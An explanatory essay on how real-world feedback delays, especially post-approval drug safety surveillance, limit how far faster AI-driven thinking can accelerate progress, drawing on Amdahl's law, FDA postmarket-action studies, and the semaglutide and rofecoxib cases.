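# How far real-world feedback delays could limit AI-accelerated progress

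## What is a feedback delay, and why does it matter more when thinking is cheap?

A feedback delay is the time between putting something into use and learning whether it worked or did harm. A programmer often learns within seconds that a line of code fails, while a forester may wait decades to find out whether a planting scheme worked. Artificial intelligence can now produce designs, proofs and drug candidates much faster than people can, but it is unclear how much of that gain carries over to fields where testing takes years.

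Mathematics is among the fields with the shortest feedback delays. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another program, written independently, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. People still had to check that the code proved the right statement, and the volunteers behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the result a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

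The European Union authorised Ozempic, a brand of the diabetes and obesity medicine semaglutide (also sold as Rybelsus and Wegovy), in February 2018. The first Danish reports of NAION, an eye condition that can cause loss of vision, reached the authorities in the summer of 2024, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). In June 2025, more than seven years after authorisation, the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that semaglutide can cause NAION (EMA, *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect*, 2025). Nobody could have counted these cases in 2018 because they had not happened yet.

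Running a computation in parallel can reduce the calendar time it takes, but this doesn't work for feedback that depends on a process with a fixed duration. For example, 64 threads can do in three minutes what might take a single thread three hours. But if a harm takes a year to develop in each patient, studying 64 patients at once doesn't make it appear any sooner.

### Why drugs reach the market with harms still unknown

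Companies test a new drug in people in three phases before a regulator approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Step 3* gives the usual sizes. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from a few months to two years. It gives early evidence on side effects and on whether the drug works, but it is too small to establish benefit. Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients, runs for one to four years, and supplies most of the safety data. Monitoring a drug, vaccine or device for harms once it is on sale is called post-marketing surveillance.

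In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common standard for drugs that people take long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. Under FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If a drug harms one user in 1,000, the chance that none of those 1,500 people is harmed is 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or about 22%. If it harms one in 10,000, the upper limit for a "very rare" side effect in European labelling, the chance is 86%. One or two cases would seldom show that the drug was the cause, because people also have strokes or lose their sight without it. Under the guideline, trials need not characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

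The group that takes the drug for a full year provides even weaker evidence. If none of 100 people suffers a serious harm in that year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no serious harms is about 5% (0.97 to the power of 100), the usual threshold for ruling something out.

A trial's size and length each limit what it can detect. A larger trial will turn up rarer harms, but if a harm takes three years to appear in anyone, a one-year trial will miss it even with a million participants. The regulators who wrote the standard reasoned that most side effects first occur within a few months of treatment, and they asked for larger or longer studies where animal data or experience with related drugs suggested that some might appear later. The standard is therefore a deliberate compromise between learning more about a drug and approving it sooner,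 and FDA's *Step 5* says that complete information about a drug's safety is impossible at the time of approval.

### The six parts of a feedback delay

The wait that follows approval is easier to reason about in pieces. For a drug, they come roughly in this order:

1. Uptake: doctors begin to prescribe the drug and the number of users grows. This can be slow enough that FDA staff planned their standard safety review of a new drug for 18 months after launch or after 10,000 patients have used it, whichever comes later.
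2. Latency: in each person who will suffer the harm, some time passes between exposure and its first appearance.
3. Accumulation: enough people must suffer the harm for it to stand out from the cases that would have happened anyway.
4. Reporting: a doctor or patient notices the problem, suspects the drug and tells someone.
5. Analysis: specialists work out whether the drug is the cause. According to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*, a trade-press report, FDA staff screen the incoming reports on certain new drugs every week for the first three years.
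6. Decision: the regulator weighs the harm against the benefit and takes a safety action, such as a withdrawal, a new warning or a letter to doctors.

Analysis and decision are work, so more staff or better software can shorten them. Reporting is mostly work too, but someone first has to suspect a link, and a doctor who sees one patient with a rare eye condition has little reason to blame a diabetes drug. Latency is only waiting. Accumulation is also waiting, but it is more flexible because it depends on person-time, the number of people observed multiplied by how long each is observed. Observing more people can sometimes substitute for observing them for more years. Uptake depends on what patients, doctors and insurers choose to do. A health system could speed it up, but only by giving the drug to more people before anyone knows what it does to them.

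The parts overlap in practice. Early users are already partway through the latency period when later users take their first dose, so adding the six durations would overstate the total.

In the semaglutide case, about a year passed between the first Danish reports and the European conclusion. During that year researchers published two studies based on Danish health registers, and the Danish Medicines Agency then urged the European committee to open a review. By the end of May 2025 the agency had received 28 Danish reports. More than six years had passed before the first one. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of that time was spent waiting for cases to occur and how much passed because nobody had connected existing cases with the drug. Faster reading of medical records would have helped only with the overlooked cases.

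### What happens when only the work gets faster

Suppose that a fraction f of some process cannot go any faster, and that the rest runs s times faster. Set the old duration to 1. The slow part still takes f, the rest now takes (1 − f)/s, and the speed-up factor, which is the old duration divided by the new one, is

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

However large s becomes, S never exceeds 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer, though Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He was writing about machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Even if that housekeeping could be reduced somewhat, Amdahl put the maximum speed at five to seven times that of a sequential machine.

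The same sum applies to a development programme that takes ten years, of which four are unavoidable waiting (f = 0.4).

| Speed of the work (s) | Time spent on work | Time spent waiting | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 | 7 months | 4 years | 4.6 years | 2.17 |
| 100 | 22 days | 4 years | 4.06 years | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 4 years | 4.006 years | 2.50 |

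A hundredfold acceleration of the work makes the whole programme about two and a half times faster. Only 22 days of work then remain, so better thinking can save at most 22 more days, far less than a method that takes a year off the waiting. At the start, speeding up the work would have helped more, since doubling its speed would have saved three years. Feedback delays therefore matter more as thinking gets faster, because they make up nearly all of the remaining time even though their length hasn't changed.

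Fixed delays may come to take up most of the time in biomedical research projects. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of desk work and 12 months of laboratory work. Biology fixes three of the laboratory months, for example because cells have to grow. If desk work were 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would shrink from 36 months to 3.6, and the three fixed months would go from 8% of the total to 83%. These speedups are optimistic. They come from the upper range of published results, many of them for single tasks, and seven of the eight senior researchers consulted for the paper thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high.

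Amdahl's law describes one fixed task, though, and people can take on more tasks when thinking is abundant. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to teams of AI agents, also gives the standard counterpoint, which the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988: with more processors, people can take on more problems in the same time. A company might run trials of fifty drug candidates at once where it would once have tried five. That could produce more good drugs per decade, if there were enough patients and clinics. Each drug would still need its four years, and any project that builds on the outcome of an earlier trial would still have to wait for it. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic foresees a tenfold compression for biology. A chain of dependent steps can be compressed that much only if unavoidable waiting makes up less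 than a tenth of its present duration.

### Thinkism

The same reasoning appears in arguments about the future of AI. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how short that period is. Takeoff speed depends partly on generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle of self-improvement.

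Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, brought slow experiments into this debate with *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, orders samples from laboratories by email, and has the parts for a nanotechnology factory two days later. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief behind this scenario, that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading everything published on the subject, because that needs experiments, and experiments on living things "take calendar time". He thought even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. He expected simulations to help, but thought people would have to test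 them against real cells, at the speed real cells work. He also accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps a good deal. His argument is strong against an overnight transformation but much weaker against one that takes five or ten years. His advice to relax about the Singularity, his word for such runaway progress, follows only if AI research itself depends on experiments as slow as those in biology.

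### Irreducible by what method?

Kelly's essay also shows how claims about unavoidable waiting can become outdated. Duraisamy recalls in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that working out the structure of one protein used to take a whole PhD thesis. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts a structure in seconds. A careful analyst in 2008 might well have counted those years of laboratory work as part of f. AlphaFold has removed that wait for a great many proteins, although this is a narrower achievement than the scenario Kelly mocked, since it predicts a protein's static shape from its sequence and does not build any nanotechnology.

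An irreducible delay is the part of a feedback delay that no known method can shorten, so any estimate of it needs a date. Hebenstreit and colleagues, for instance, deliberately left out the possibility that simulations might replace biological experiments, because they considered such changes hard to predict. Their figure of three fixed months therefore applies only to laboratories that keep working as they do now.

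It is easy to set f too high by treating avoidable waits as irreducible. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays in biomedical research, including mouse colonies that take many months to breed and grant applications that take 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Of these two, only the breeding time is set by biology. Peer review also involves avoidable waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite figures of 17 weeks for the process and about six hours of reviewing per round. Blekhman also describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company did this largely by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Very little of the waiting it removed depended on how fast anyone could think, but all of it was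 reducible.

Even a very clever model can't eliminate every wait. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already spent decades measuring, an effort that Duraisamy guesses took 100,000 PhD-years. There is no comparable archive for the effects of a new kind of drug after twenty years of use. Older, similar drugs can suggest some of those effects, but nobody can measure them directly until people have taken the new drug for twenty years.

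## How long after approval do regulators act on a drug's harms?

Semaglutide had been authorised in Europe for more than seven years when regulators concluded that it can cause NAION. Researchers check how typical such a wait is by looking up the date of the first safety action, if any, on every new drug from some period. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* for the 560 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, after a median follow-up of 12.1 years, FDA had taken a safety action on 130 of them, or 23.2%.

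The count covers withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and safety communications, which are public notices about a risk. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, only 1.4% of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, while 14.5% gained a boxed warning and 13.8% prompted a safety communication.

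### The 2007 law and the first five years

Doernberg and colleagues examined whether the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 had changed the timing. Before the act, FDA could only ask companies to commit in writing to post-approval studies. The act let FDA require such studies and fine companies that didn't comply, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) explains. It also set deadlines for negotiating a label change and let FDA impose one if the talks failed.

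Older drugs have had more time to face regulatory action, so this comparison counts only actions within five years of approval. FDA acted on 34 of the 164 drugs it approved before the act took effect in March 2008 (20.7%) and on 57 of the 396 it approved afterwards (14.4%). Among the 91 drugs it acted on, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The middle half of the times ran from 2.0 to 4.2 years before the act and from 1.3 to 2.5 years after it.

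These medians cover only drugs on which FDA acted within five years of approval, so neither could have exceeded five years. If actions were spread evenly across that window, the median would be 2.5 years no matter how slowly harms came to light in the long run. The medians exclude another 39 drugs whose first action came more than five years after approval.

The median fell mostly because late first actions became scarcer. FDA took a first action on about 10% of the older drugs between 3.1 and five years after approval, but on fewer than 4% of the newer ones between 2.5 and five years. Quick actions became only a little more common. By 1.8 years after approval, FDA had acted on half of the 57 newer drugs, or about 7% of all 396. By 2.0 years, it had acted on a quarter of the 34 older ones, or about 5% of all 164. FDA may now be finding in year two the harms it used to find in year four, which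 would be good news. But the newer drugs may simply be safer, or their slower harms may have gone unnoticed, and neither would mean that FDA had become faster.

Doernberg and colleagues also compared the time to first action after adjusting for the kind of drug and the route to approval. They report a time ratio, the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the time to an event. For approval after the act, the ratio was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.07. The best estimate is that newer drugs took 60% less time to reach their first action than older ones, but the data are compatible with anything from an 85% cut to a 7% increase. The difference isn't statistically significant, but an interval this wide isn't good evidence of no difference, so "largely unchanged" in AJMC's headline is stronger than the interval supports.

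Even the clearer result, the drop from 3.1 to 1.8 years, may not be due to the act. The researchers said their design could not establish causes, although they thought the new labelling powers could account for earlier actions. The new median also falls shortly after 18 months, when FDA staff planned their standard safety review of a new drug, so the review schedule may explain part of the drop.

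The power to order studies helps only if companies carry them out. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported from FDA records that many post-approval studies of drugs and medical devices were behind schedule or overdue. Two months earlier, *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) described research finding that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs given such obligations at approval. Both can be true, because a study that finishes years late still counts as complete. The lateness matters more here because it delays feedback on a drug's harms.

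### Why the share fell from 32% to 23%

An earlier study by Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found a higher figure. It followed 222 new drugs until February 2017, and FDA took safety actions on 71 of them, or 32.0%. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the times ran from 2.5 to 6.0 years. Semaglutide's seven years were slow by that standard, but not extremely so. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The withdrawn drugs were Bextra and Zelnorm, which carried cardiovascular risks, and Raptiva, which raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection (KFF Health News, *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*).

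Both teams counted the same three kinds of action, and their median follow-up was almost identical, at 11.7 and 12.1 years. The difference seems to come from the drugs approved after 2010. If both teams classified the 2001–2010 approvals the same way, at least 71 of Doernberg's 130 affected drugs belong to that decade, leaving at most 59 among the roughly 338 approved from 2011 to 2019. That is about 17%, roughly half of Downing's share.

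Part of the gap is a matter of time. A drug approved in December 2019 had only five years in which to attract an action, while every drug in Downing's study had at least six and many had more than twelve. But the comparison over equal five-year windows also shows a decline, from 20.7% to 14.4%, so shorter follow-up is probably not the whole explanation. (The decline itself narrowly misses statistical significance.)

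The mix of drugs could also matter. In Downing's data, FDA acted on 60% of psychiatric drugs but 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases, as Fricker reported for the cancer news service ecancer. If companies bring out more cancer drugs and fewer psychiatric ones, the overall share falls even if safety and regulators' speed stay the same for each type of drug.

### What longer follow-up adds

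A drug with no boxed warning six years after approval may get one later or never. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because follow-up ended before the event happened. Counting these drugs as safe underestimates the share of drugs that are harmful, and excluding them overestimates it.

In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) searched 26 annual editions of the Physicians' Desk Reference, a compendium of US drug labels, for boxed warnings that were absent when a drug first appeared. Of the 548 drugs that FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 (10.2%) had gained such a warning or left the market by 2000. Yet the researchers estimated a drug's chance of either event over 25 years at 20%.

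The second figure comes from the Kaplan–Meier method. It divides the years after approval into short intervals and, for each one, takes the number of drugs that suffer the event, d, out of the number still under observation and so far unaffected, n. The chance of getting through all the intervals unaffected is the product

(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

Suppose 100 drugs were approved ten years ago and another 100 five years ago. In their first five years, 10 drugs in each group gain a boxed warning. In the next five, 9 of the 90 remaining older drugs do. In total, 29 of the 200 drugs, or 14.5%, have gained a warning, but the estimated ten-year risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The method assumes that the newer drugs will gain warnings in their next five years at the same rate as the older ones did. Its estimates for the years long after approval also rest on very few drugs, which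 in Lasser's study were those approved in the mid-1970s.

In the same study, half of the new boxed warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Withdrawals came sooner, half of them within two years. Lasser and other researchers later extended the work to 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009, in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014). Half of the boxed warnings in that study came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, and one withdrawal came after 30, according to The Hospitalist's *Expediting drug approvals may compromise safety*. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the seven-year figure includes withdrawals. Still, a longer study period should produce a longer median, because slow harms that had not been detected by 2000 had more time to emerge.

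Studies that start from a regulator's action and look back to the drug's approval find even longer delays. In *Evaluation of FDA safety-related drug label changes in 2010*, Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013) found a median of 11 years since approval for the 371 drugs whose labels changed for safety reasons that year. In Spain, most of the drugs that the regulator withdrew after safety alerts had been on sale for decades, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*. Looking back catches late harms that a ten-year study of new drugs would miss. But the result also depends on the age of the drugs in use, so a country whose doctors prescribe mostly old medicines will show long delays even if its regulator acts quickly.

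### What counts as an action

The results depend as much on what counts as an action as on the length of follow-up. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs. Under accelerated approval, FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage, in place of a later outcome such as survival. FDA took a safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs, or 69.2%, compared with Doernberg's 23.2%. Thirty-three of the 36 had new entries in the ordinary "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which Doernberg did not count. Six drugs gained boxed warnings, four prompted safety communications and two left the market, so Doernberg's definition would have counted at most 12 of the 52, or 23%.

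*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* shows the same effect within a single set of drugs, medicines for rare diseases that FDA approved from 1999 to 2018. About 69% had a safety-related label change, but only 14.5% faced severe action, meaning a boxed warning, suspension or withdrawal from the market.

| Study | Drugs | Actions counted | Share affected | Time from approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
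| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, approved 2001–2019 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 23.2% | Median 3.1 years before the 2007 act and 1.8 after (first five years only) |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Same three | 32.0% | Median 4.2 years |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings | 10.2% (20% estimated over 25 years) | Half within 7 years |
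| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | Same three, plus ordinary label warnings | 69.2% | Median 2.2 years |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | About 214, approved 1999–2018 | Boxed warnings, suspensions, withdrawals | 14.5% | Mean 4.0 years |

### Which drugs draw earlier action

Doernberg and colleagues separately analysed 260 drugs approved after October 2013, when the breakthrough therapy designation was in force. That designation and the older "fast track" are meant to speed promising drugs for serious diseases to market. A time ratio below 1 means an earlier first action.

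| Characteristic | Time ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough therapy | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |
| FDA review longer than 400 days | 0.16 | 0.03–0.73 |
| Fast track | 0.22 | 0.08–0.64 |
| Small molecule rather than biologic | 0.24 | 0.07–0.81 |
| Study required by FDA at approval | 0.35 | 0.15–0.80 |
| Orphan drug (for a rare disease) | 8.29 | 2.43–28.27 |

The intervals are very wide, so the ranking means little, but the result for orphan drugs has a plausible explanation. Few people take a drug for a rare disease, so person-time builds up slowly, and the researchers point to the difficulty of detecting harms in small groups of patients. Regulators may also tolerate more risk when patients have few alternatives. The FDA suspended the leukaemia drug Iclusig in 2013 over life-threatening blood clots, then let it return two months later because it judged the benefits for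 a narrow group of patients to outweigh the risks.

Orphan drugs also show that looking only at drugs with an action is misleading. Their average time to a first severe action was 4.0 years, close to Downing's median for new drugs in general. But that average leaves out the roughly 85% of orphan drugs that had no severe action. The eightfold time ratio takes those drugs into account, and they explain most of the slowness.

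Drugs approved through faster routes tend to face more regulatory action afterwards. In Downing's study, drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety actions. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a cohort of 382 drugs in which those with expedited approval averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, against 0.68 for those with standard approval. The 2014 study found a similar pattern when it compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law that funded faster reviews. At up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law had gained a boxed warning or left the market, against 21.2 of every 100 approved before it, though the study could not show that the law caused the difference. A drug approved on less evidence leaves more to discover afterwards, but urgent drugs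 for very sick people may also be more toxic to begin with.

Downing and colleagues found that drugs FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety actions as other drugs, perhaps because strong applications are quick to approve. Actions were nearly twice as frequent for drugs approved close to the regulatory deadline. This fits the early actions that Doernberg found after long reviews, since a difficult application takes longer to review and may contain hints of later problems.

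Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose mandatory follow-up studies included safety analyses, and for 24 of the other 39. They suggest that active searching may uncover more harms. But FDA tends to order studies where it already suspects a harm, which would also produce this pattern.

The two main studies found opposite patterns for biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. Downing found nearly twice the rate of regulatory actions for biologics as for other drugs, while Doernberg found that regulators acted sooner on small molecules, which are conventional chemical drugs. The studies cover different approval years and use different statistical measures, so neither result should be taken as a fixed property of a type of medicine.

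### From first report to withdrawal

None of these studies separates the time it takes to notice a harm from the time it takes to respond. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) tried to separate the two for withdrawals worldwide between 1953 and 2013. It recorded the dates of each product's launch, the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal in any country. The table gives medians, with the range for the middle half of products in brackets.

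| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because the medians of the parts need not sum to the median of the whole. The ten-year wait for newer products therefore doesn't split into four years of noticing and three of deciding. The table does show that years often passed between a published warning and regulators' action.

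Onakpoya and colleagues found that the first reports of harm came sooner for more recent drugs, and they credit better monitoring for most of the improvement. But their study design would produce some of this trend even if monitoring had not improved. Their list ends in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 can appear only if it was reported and withdrawn within eight years, while a drug launched in 1955 had almost six decades. Shortening the study period has a large effect on the median time from approval to withdrawal. It fell from 18 years to 3 when Onakpoya and colleagues limited their data to 1990–2009, the period covered by a Canadian study of withdrawn drugs that found a median of 3.5 years.

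That distortion should also have shortened the interval from first report to withdrawal, but the researchers found no consistent decrease for drugs launched after 1960. This suggests that regulators and companies did not get much faster at deciding whether to withdraw a drug.

The same team had already studied the most serious cases in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* (2015). Of 81 such drugs launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, 12 during the second year, and the other 38 (47%) later. The first recorded death attributed to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

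Not all of that time was wasted. The first report looks decisive in hindsight because the researchers studied only drugs that were later withdrawn and did not count the many early reports that led nowhere. But often nobody looked for better evidence. Case reports were the strongest evidence available for 71% of the 462 withdrawals. The 2015 paper also cites a check on 63 suspected reactions described in medical journals in 1997, which found that 52 never received a detailed follow-up study.

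### When could anyone have known?

The time between a drug's approval and a regulator's action can reveal little about how long a harm takes to appear. Lasser and colleagues list six ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, that gained a boxed warning against use in pregnancy. The harm takes no longer than a pregnancy to appear, but the warning came 11.7 years after approval for captopril, 7.0 for enalapril, 5.0 for lisinopril, 1.9 for ramipril, 1.6 for fosinopril and 1.5 for benazepril. Adding each delay to the drug's approval date gives the start of 1993 for all six, the date the researchers assigned to that year's edition of the label compendium. The warnings reflected one conclusion about the whole class, so the delays differ only because the drugs were approved in different years.

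Warnings can also lag behind what regulators already know. Beta-blockers, another group of heart drugs, can make coronary disease worse if a patient stops them abruptly. Timolol got a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, and Lasser and colleagues found three more beta-blockers with no such warning. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that 14 of 19 new boxed warnings for monoclonal antibodies, a large family of biologics, followed an ordinary FDA warning about the same danger, by a median of 3.6 years.

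Evidence of a drug's harms sometimes arrives late because nobody has run the right study. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, the report that linked epoetin, an anaemia drug, to deaths and tumour growth in breast cancer patients came 13 years after approval. The report came from a trial that an independent safety committee had stopped. An earlier trial might have found the problem.

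Regulators can also act before they have firm knowledge of a harm. Under the 2007 act, FDA publishes lists of possible safety signals, and it may issue a public communication while still evaluating one. FDA stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has found that the drug carries the risk. Some of the safety communications in these studies may therefore mark the start of an investigation.

An estimated 30.8% of the new drugs that FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 had drawn a regulatory action by their tenth year, usually between two and a half and six years after approval. For some older drugs, the delay ran to decades. The observed delay for each harm is an upper limit on the irreducible delay, because the methods of the day found the harm in that time. That limit can be far above the true value, as it was for captopril. These studies set no limit for harms that nobody has found yet,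 including any that take decades to develop in each patient. The median delay of 4.2 years is therefore not an estimate of f, the unavoidable waiting in Amdahl's law. Downing thought regulators could do better, and told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that linking medical records, patient registries and insurance claims might reveal harms sooner.

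## How much of the wait can more patients and better data remove?

Linking medical records, as Downing proposed, helps where a delay comes from a shortage of cases or from nobody noticing the cases that exist. The shortage is the easier of the two to calculate. If a harm strikes each person with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a harm strikes 1 user in 10,000 per year and never occurs without the drug, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 30,000 person-years of follow-up. A health system can collect these by following 30,000 people for a year or 360,000 people for a month, provided the risk starts with the first dose. A 95% chance of seeing at least three cases requires about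 63,000 person-years.

In reverse, the rule means that after n person-years without a case, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. *Using health plan data to improve post-marketing safety* (Platt, 2007) gives the example of Menactra, a meningitis vaccine approved in the United States in 2005. Doctors and others had reported 15 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, within 42 days of vaccination. Federal researchers checked the linked records of about 7 million health-plan members and found no cases after 98,514 doses. But those doses had yielded only 11,000 person-years, so the true rate could still have been as high as 27 per 100,000 person-years, against a normal rate of one or two. Unless the extra risk was very large, an answer from that database was several years away, according to *Challenges for the FDA* (2007), the Institute of Medicine's summary of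 a drug-safety workshop.

### Why a common harm needs more data

Heart attacks happen with or without a drug, so researchers have to find an excess over the background rate. Let b be the background rate and e the excess. In N person-years, the expected number of heart attacks is bN without the drug's effect and (b + e)N with it. A count like this varies by chance by about its own square root. If researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the harm, they need roughly

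N = 1.645² × (√b + √(b + e))² / e²

Suppose the background is 15 heart attacks per 10,000 person-years and the drug adds one more. N is then about 1.7 million person-years, more than 50 times what researchers would need to detect the same harm with no background. This assumes they know the background rate exactly. If they have to measure it in a comparison group of equal size, they need about 3.4 million person-years in each group.

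The excess is squared in this formula, so large effects need far less data. That matters for the best-known case of a common harm.

### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug. About 80 million people had taken it by then. The decisive trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in people with a history of bowel polyps. Among those on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clot-related event in 3,059 patient-years, against 26 in 3,327 patient-years on placebo. The excess was about 72 events per 10,000 patient-years. By the formula above, about 2,300 person-years of use would be enough to detect that excess against a known background rate. A million users accumulate that much in a day, so a shortage of users can't explain a wait of more than five years.

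Warnings had come much earlier. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told the US Senate that a Merck study done before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people against heart attacks and that rofecoxib was safe. The FDA changed rofecoxib's label in April 2002.

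The trials available at the time were enough to test Merck's explanation. By the end of 2000, trials in people with joint or back pain had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Pooled, they show a heart attack rate among rofecoxib users 2.30 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Some of those trials used naproxen, but HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* describes a later analysis of only placebo-controlled trials, where naproxen could not have affected the result. By December 2000, those trials showed 2.18 times the rate of death or clot-related events with rofecoxib as with placebo. Observational studies available by 2004 estimated naproxen's protective effect at about 14%. Protection of that size would make a harmless drug look 1.16 times as risky as naproxen, much less than VIGOR's fivefold difference.

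The early evidence was a little less clear than it looks in hindsight. The excess in the placebo-controlled trials fell from 118% in December 2000 to 35% six months later, and was 43% when the drug was withdrawn. Even so, FDA had VIGOR's results for 51 of the 64 months between launch and withdrawal, so most of the delay was in analyzing the evidence and deciding what to do.

Researchers also disagree about how long the risk takes to appear. In APPROVe, the two groups' risks diverged only after 18 months of treatment, and Merck took this to mean that shorter use was safe. But the pooled trials showed similar relative risks whether they lasted longer or shorter than six months, and VIGOR found an excess risk in little over a year.

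### How active surveillance works

Most monitoring of approved drugs has relied on passive surveillance, in which doctors, patients and companies report harms they suspect. This gives regulators an incomplete count of cases and often no count of users, so they can't calculate a rate. Passive surveillance is especially weak at detecting when a drug causes a common disease. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib in the World Health Organization's database. The first report arrived in late 2003, and the total crossed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors and patients reported them once publicity led them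 to suspect the drug.

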